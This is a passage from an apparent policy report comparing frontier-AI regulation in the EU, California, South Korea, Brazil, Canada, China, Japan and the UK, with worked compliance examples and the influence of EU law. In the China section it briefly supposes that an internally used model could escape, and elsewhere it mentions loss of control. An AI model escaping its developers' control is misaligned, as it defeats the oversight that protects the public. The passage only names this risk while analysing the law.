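Anthropic's framework requires high spending or high revenue, not both. It would therefore apply its full set of duties to a laboratory that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $3 billion a year, but earns $10 million because it has hardly any products. In California and New York, the same laboratory would be an ordinary frontier developer, so it would not have to write a safety framework or face the main penalties. It would also fall outside the "large" category in the July FRONTIER text, which requires both spending and revenue. The laboratory's models could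 be as dangerous as anyone's, so of these tests Anthropic's combination comes closest to the goal of regulating Ball and Ramakrishnan's well-resourced developers, whatever they sell.

None of the bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any that fail by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). To enact a bill, they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and AP reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

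### One model under two laws

A hypothetical American company has $800 million in yearly revenue. In March 2027 it releases a new language model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, to customers in California and the EU. It offers the model through an API and keeps the parameters private.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Presumed to be in the upper tier | Not a frontier model |
| Notice to the authorities | Within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | None |
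| Information for companies that build on the model | Required | Not required by SB 53 |
| Training data | Public summary, plus a copyright policy | Public documentation under a separate law |
| Evaluation and risk reduction | Required | Not required by SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Required | Not required by SB 53 |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $24 million | None under SB 53 |

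The company could ask the European Commission to accept that its model poses no systemic risk, but the duties would apply in the meantime. In California it has nothing to contest because it has not met the compute test. Its revenue is well above $500 million, but the revenue test applies only to companies that have met the compute test.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that about 53 models will be above the EU's threshold but below California's by the end of 2026.

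Suppose the company then uses another 8 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning to improve the same model. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so California treats the company as a large frontier developer. It has to publish a framework and a fuller transparency report, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. In the EU the model stays in the same tier, though a Code signatory would have to reassess the model's risks. If the company's revenue were $300 million, California would require only the basic report, incident reports, honest statements and whistleblower protection.

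The two laws may also count compute differently. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission includes if the data are private. If the company used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data, its total would be 1.1 × 10^26 under the Commission's method but arguably 9 × 10^25 under SB 53.

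### Do ordinary models need duties of their own?

American lawmakers have given fairly consistent reasons for leaving other models alone. The California legislature wanted to alert the public to serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, praised it for focusing on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If the aim is to prevent disasters, requiring developers to document the architecture of a mid-sized model adds little.

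Another reason is that companies building on AI models in the United States have less need for a legal right to the model developer's information. The EU's documentation duties exist largely because companies that build high-risk products will have to prove that those products meet the AI Act's requirements. The United States has no general federal law of that kind, so a company that builds a recruitment tool there has no comparable file to complete.

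But it can still need the information. Since January 2026, Illinois House Bill 3773 has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups of workers and applicants (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). Suppose an Illinois employer buys a recruitment tool built on the model in the example. If the tool marks down older applicants, the employer may be liable. The software company that made the tool cannot look inside the model, and SB 53 gives it no right to ask how the developer tested for bias. Even for models above 10^26 FLOP, the transparency report covers intended uses and catastrophic risks but not bias. In Europe, the software company would have that right if the developer had signed the Code.

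Two things narrow the gap. First, under an earlier law, Assembly Bill 2013, California requires developers of generative AI systems of any size to post documentation on their training data if they have released or substantially modified a system since 2022 and offer it to Californians. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) summarises this duty, which is the nearest American equivalent of a baseline tier. Second, any developer that sells in Europe has to prepare the EU's documents anyway. American customers can read the training summary, which is public. They have no right to the more detailed documentation for downstream providers, but the developer would lose little by sharing it.

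The burden argument is sound for testing and risk mitigation, which small developers would find expensive. It is much weaker for documentation, because Stanford CRFM estimated that most items would cost developers very little extra. A state could require developers to answer reasonable questions from business customers without adopting anything else from the EU's law.

Congress has considered moving in the opposite direction. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data, among the laws affected, and that state rules on the use of AI would have stayed in force. Illinois, for example,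 could still have held an employer responsible for a biased recruitment tool.

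## What have other countries chosen?

South Korea, like California, puts safety duties on the AI trained with the most compute but has no baseline duties for ordinary foundation models. Brazil's Senate has approved a bill that is closer to the EU's design, with two levels of duties. China regulates services offered to the public, Japan and the United Kingdom rely mainly on cooperation, and Canada's proposal lapsed before becoming law.

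### South Korea: an upper tier on its own

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of its rules depend on how companies use AI. They cover "high-impact" systems in listed fields such as hiring, lending and health care, and require companies to tell users when a product uses generative AI and to label the output. Article 32 instead depends on training compute.

Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, translates the article. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A government decree applies these duties only to a system that meets three conditions:

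- its training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

In the EU, crossing the compute threshold is enough to trigger the duties, and the provider must make the case for an exemption. A Korean company can cross a threshold ten times higher and still be outside the rules if its system does not meet both of the other conditions. Article 32 also does not let the ministry designate systems below the threshold, so it could not cover a model that matched the best ones with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission would presume that such a model belonged in the upper tier.

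Very few systems reach the Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Park writes that no Korean model does, but that two American models, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, probably do, based on Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^26 respectively. Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate for GPT-4.5 was below 10^26, so an outsider relying on its estimates would have placed the model first below the threshold and then above it.

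The likely candidates are foreign, so the ministry depends on another rule to reach them. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a company without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative. The triggers include 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in yearly revenue, 10 billion won in yearly revenue from AI services, and an average of a million Korean users a day. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the representative's tasks include submitting the Article 32 results.

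South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, whereas the EU's is never below €15 million. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to notify users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. A breach of Article 32 is not among them, so a developer with poor risk management would probably receive an order first and be fined only if it ignored that order. A suspension order could cost a large company far more than the fine.

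The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year, until January 2027 or later, in which it will investigate companies and impose these fines only in exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Officials said they might extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

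#### The draft rules of August 2026

The ministry still had to specify how companies should carry out Article 32. This account of its draft notice comes from comments by the Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the draft, a company would have to report a safety accident within 24 hours of learning of it. Within 7 days of that report, it would have to describe its first response, and within 15 days, send a final account of the cause, the damage, any remaining risk and its plan to prevent a repeat.

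These deadlines are shorter than those in Europe, where the Code of Practice allows between 2 and 15 days for a first report. The Alliance also objects that the draft defines an accident too vaguely. The definition covers cases where a risk to fundamental rights has materialised, and the fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include privacy, reputation and property. Companies might therefore report trivial errors, or assess fewer risks so that they have less to report. The second seems less likely, since Article 32 requires them to assess risks anyway, but a clearer definition would help the ministry too.

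The draft also differs from the EU's rules on modified models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a customer fine-tunes it with another 2.5 × 10^25. The total of 1.05 × 10^26 crosses the Korean threshold. If the other two conditions are met, the customer would take on all the Article 32 duties, including those for the original training, which it knows little about. The original developer would have none, because its model is below the threshold. In the EU, the developer would already be in the upper tier, and the customer would not normally count as a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. The Alliance reasonably asks the ministry to limit the customer's duties to the risks that its changes create, but that would leave the original training uncovered unless the ministry also lowered the threshold.

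The Alliance wanted the ministry to wait for an expert group, formed in March 2026, that is reviewing the whole Act. The Alliance expects the group to consider whether compute is still a suitable trigger and whether the duties should apply to models or to finished systems. The Act is unclear on the second point, although only models have training compute in the ordinary sense.

#### What companies that build on a model get

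*Korea's New AI Law*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, notes that the Act sets no separate duties for general-purpose AI. A Korean software company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model therefore has no equivalent of the EU's Article 53.

The high-impact rules partly make up for this. Companies that supply high-impact systems must prepare an explanation of how the system reaches its results and an overview of its training data, as far as technically feasible. But the ministry's guideline covers hiring systems only if they are fully automated, so a tool that ranks applicants for a human recruiter would generally not be covered. The ministry said few uses of AI currently count as high-impact, apart from highly automated cars.

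For systems that do qualify, Park criticises the ministry's reading of whom the Act protects. In the EU, the recruitment rules protect the job applicant, and both the tool's maker and the employer have duties. The Korean ministry treats the employer as a "user" whom the maker must protect. The only measure that directly benefits the applicant is an impact assessment, which companies need only "endeavor" to carry out. Park, a law professor, has taken part in this dispute, advising the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU and later helping to prepare proposals to amend the Act. The criticism is still persuasive, because applicants cannot negotiate with the supplier as employers can.

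Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act in several directions, according to Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. One, by the opposition politician Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, a power similar to the Commission's power of designation. In November the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, decided that ministries should consider amending the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones (Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일*). Any stronger rules for the most capable models are therefore likely to go into Article 32 or next to it.

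### Brazil: two levels without a compute threshold

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. In 2026, Park listed it as still under review in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. If the deputies amend the bill, it will go back to the Senate.

The bill follows the EU in sorting AI by use, with prohibited and high-risk categories, and it has a separate section for "general-purpose and generative" systems. Under the Senate's text, the developer of any such system must keep documentation and carry out a preliminary assessment of its risks, including whether it could pose a systemic risk. If it could, the developer must do the following before putting it on the market:

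- describe the underlying model;
- document its tests and analyses, and the risks that it could not reduce;
- use only data that it collected and handled lawfully, under appropriate data governance;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- use applicable standards to reduce energy use and waste;
- write technical documentation and intelligible instructions for the companies that build on the system.

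The Brazilian text sets no compute threshold for the upper level. It defines systemic risk by a system's potential for significant negative effects on individual and social fundamental rights, whereas the EU's definition starts from capabilities that match the most advanced models. A mediocre chatbot with tens of millions of Brazilian users could therefore pose a systemic risk in Brazil but probably not in Europe. The advantage is that the law could reach harms such as mass discrimination, which the EU's definition largely leaves out. However, developers make the first assessment without a number to check it against, so two with similar systems could easily reach different answers.

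Brazil and the EU also assign different duties to each level. Brazil's upper-level duties are largely those the EU imposes on all model developers, plus a duty to document risks. A developer in Brazil whose model poses no systemic risk would therefore owe downstream companies less information than in Europe. This matters most to small Brazilian firms that build high-risk products on such models.

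Brazil's bill is stricter on copyright than the EU's law. Every developer that trains on protected works would have to publish a summary of them, and rightsholders would be entitled to payment for commercial uses. The EU requires a copyright policy and a summary but no payment. The maximum fine in the Senate's text is 50 million reais per violation or, for a company, 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil.

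### Canada: one set of duties for every general-purpose system

Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy. The original text regulated "high-impact" systems and had no specific rules for general-purpose ones. In November 2023, while the EU's trilogue was deadlocked, the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee amendments that would have added such rules.

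Before first making a general-purpose system available, a company would have had to assess the harm its foreseeable uses could cause, reduce the risks, and test whether its measures worked. It would also have had to describe the system's capabilities, limitations and risks in plain language, and help people recognise content the system had generated. The amendments had no upper tier, so a small developer would have had the same kind of duties as OpenAI, as it would have under the European Parliament's Article 28b.

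The bill was still in committee when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, so it lapsed with the session. Evan Solomon became Canada's first minister for AI that May and said in June that the government would put less emphasis on regulation.

Canada still has a voluntary code from September 2023 for advanced generative systems. Signatories accept some measures for all such systems and further ones, such as publishing information on capabilities and limitations, for systems available to the public. The further measures therefore depend on who can use a system, a distinction China also makes in binding rules.

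### China: rules for services offered to the public

China has no general AI law and no compute threshold. It has issued separate regulations for particular applications, starting with recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and synthetic content such as deepfakes in January 2023. The rules most relevant to foundation models are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. A group of scholars published a draft general law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

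The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Companies and research institutes that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public are exempt. Providers must go through a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities only if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning that it could shape what people think or prompt them to act together. A general chatbot open to everyone normally meets this condition.

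The process has several steps:

1. The provider assesses its own service, covering the training data, the model's output and its safety measures.
2. It applies to the internet regulator's office in its province. The application includes the assessment, the user agreement, the rules that staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the application and can test the model, then passes it to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.
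4. Once the filing is complete, the service can operate and appears on a public list.

The algorithm filing is a separate form that covers the provider's name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of application, a self-assessment and the information the provider will publish.

A technical document from 2024 specifies the tests. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The provider must also check that the model refuses the questions it should refuse and answers most of the others. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Other risks include discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

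The 2024 document requires a company that builds its chatbot on another developer's model to use a model that has completed filing. A company that merely connects to such a model usually needs only a lighter registration with the regulator's local office. By the end of 2024 the regulator had recorded 302 completed filings and 105 registrations.

China's system works differently from the EU's. Suppose a start-up trains a small model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP and offers it as a public chatbot. In the EU, the model would probably fall below the general-purpose threshold, leaving the start-up with no duties under Articles 53 and 55, but in China the start-up would have to complete the whole procedure before launch. If another company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it only inside its own laboratories, the Chinese measures exempt the company, although its model could cause far more damage if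 somebody stole it or it escaped.

The Chinese procedure is closer to a licence than anything in the EU's rules for models, since a public service is supposed to complete the filing before it launches. Regulators see test results before release, which is not always true of the European AI Office. The procedure is well suited to controlling what a chatbot tells millions of people, but poorly suited to the risks at the centre of the EU's Code of Practice. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance and creates no duties for the most capable models.

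### Japan: a law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology in May 2025. It creates a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with the government's measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give the companies guidance and advice, but it cannot fine them under this law. Park describes the approach as "soft law".

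In February 2024 a working group of politicians from Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an outline of a stricter law for developers of large foundation models. The government would have designated developers above a certain scale, and they would have had to test their models for safety, share information about risks, protect the models against attack and report regularly on their compliance. Violations could have led to penalties. The 2025 law does not include the designation system, the duties or the penalties.

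Japan sets out additional expectations for advanced AI in its AI Guidelines for Business, first issued in April 2024. The guidelines give principles for every company, then a further list for companies involved with the most advanced systems. The list comes from the G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan launched in 2023, and includes outside testing before release, incident reporting and protection of model parameters. This upper tier has no fixed threshold and is not legally binding.

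Japan's AI Safety Institute provides methods but does not supervise developers. The table of contents of its *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) lists work on evaluation methods and guides, international standards, and cooperation with other countries and industry. Developers can use such guides, but the institute cannot require them to test their models. Japan's approach also costs smaller developers very little, which was one of its aims, since the government wanted companies to use AI more.

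### The United Kingdom: a bill that kept moving

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government chose to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection. Park quotes its promise not to assign "rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies". France, Germany and Italy took the same position eight months later and applied it to models as well.

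The government began to qualify that position in February 2024. In its response to a public consultation, it proposed no law but set out a case for eventually placing binding duties on the few developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. It reasoned that their models cut across the remits of existing regulators and that voluntary commitments might not be enough.

Labour won the general election that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, the new government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but its list of bills did not include a specific AI bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent body.

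In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, and *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill, possibly also dealing with copyright, in the next parliamentary session. That bill would be more contentious than the original proposal, which covered only a few developers.

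The testing has continued without a law. Ansari's April 2026 description of the British approach has the institute evaluating models before release by agreement with their developers. Ansari points out that this avoids a compute threshold that goes out of date, since the institute can choose which models matter. But it depends on companies continuing to take part, and the institute cannot verify compliance if one objects.

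The UK has much of the testing capacity that the European AI Office is still building, but none of its legal powers. The UK's AI Security Institute cannot demand a model's parameters, stop a release or fine a developer for withholding information. Developers have a reason to cooperate because the institute finds flaws they want to know about, but that reason is weakest for a company with something to hide.

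### The choices side by side

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Baseline duties for models | Frontier duties | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | General-purpose model; presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Documentation, information for downstream companies, copyright policy, training summary | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Binding |
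| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and broad, significant risk | None; separate notice and labelling rules for generative AI | Risk management, accident response, results sent to the ministry | Binding, with a grace period until at least January 2027 |
| Brazil | Developer's assessment of systemic risk | Documentation and preliminary risk assessment | Documented tests and risks, data governance, training summary, instructions | Binding if enacted; Senate text of 2024 |
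| Canada | General-purpose system | Risk assessment and reduction, plain-language description | None separate | Lapsed in January 2025; voluntary code remains |
| China | Generative AI service for the public that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing, for the service | None | Binding |
| Japan | None in the law | Voluntary principles for all companies | Voluntary principles for advanced systems | Voluntary, apart from a general duty to cooperate |
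| United Kingdom | None | None | Testing by agreement | Voluntary; promised bill not enacted |

### How far the EU's text shaped these choices

The evidence of EU influence is strongest for South Korea, though it concerns the country's AI law as a whole more than its rules for advanced AI. Park writes that South Korea modelled its law on the EU's but made it less strict. Park gives two motives for following the EU: the ministry wanted to extend its authority over AI and pass a law quickly, and civil-society groups and progressive lawmakers wanted European-style protections. Korea had planned an AI law since December 2019, but Park recalls that the ministry sought expert advice immediately after the European Commission proposed its own in 2021. IAPP confirms that the drafters referred to the EU's Act, among other international sources, for their concepts and duties.

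The Korean law also drew on Canada's bill. Park traces the term "high-impact AI" to that bill. A commentary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, finds provisions in the Korean law similar to both the European and the Canadian texts, including those on safety, transparency and reporting. Some of the provisions that resemble European ones may therefore have reached the Korean law through the Canadian bill.

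Park links Article 32 of the Korean law to the declarations of the international AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and partly to California's vetoed SB 1047. The article uses the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the law has no European-style baseline of duties for all models. ECIPE's argument that the Korean law is not an offshoot of EU law is therefore strong for the rules on models but weak for the rules on high-impact uses.

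Brazil's bill contains the clearest borrowing on general-purpose AI, apparently from the European Parliament's Article 28b, which the EU abandoned. Most of the bill's upper-level duties match items in that article, some almost word for word. Applying them only to systems with systemic risk matches the EU's later compromise. This mixture would explain why the upper level contains so many documentation duties and no compute threshold. The borrowing is inferred from the wording, but so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

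In Canada, the minister told the committee in 2023 that one aim of the amendments was to align the bill with the EU's Act and the laws of other advanced economies. The EU had not yet agreed on its two tiers, so the amendments could not have been based on them.

The other three countries show little sign of European influence. China's filing system for algorithms dates from 2022 and its generative AI rules from the summer of 2023, both before the trilogue discussed tiers. Japan and the UK knew the European design and chose differently. Japan may even have influenced Europe, because France, Germany and Italy cited the Hiroshima principles in their paper against the tiers.

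The EU's rules can also affect companies in countries that do not copy them. A Korean developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe has to prepare documentation that Korean law does not require. In July 2026 South Korea's AI Safety Institute published a Korean-language guide to the EU's Code of Practice (Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026)). The Business Software Alliance cited the EU's Act and California's law as examples to follow when it asked the Korean ministry for longer reporting deadlines.
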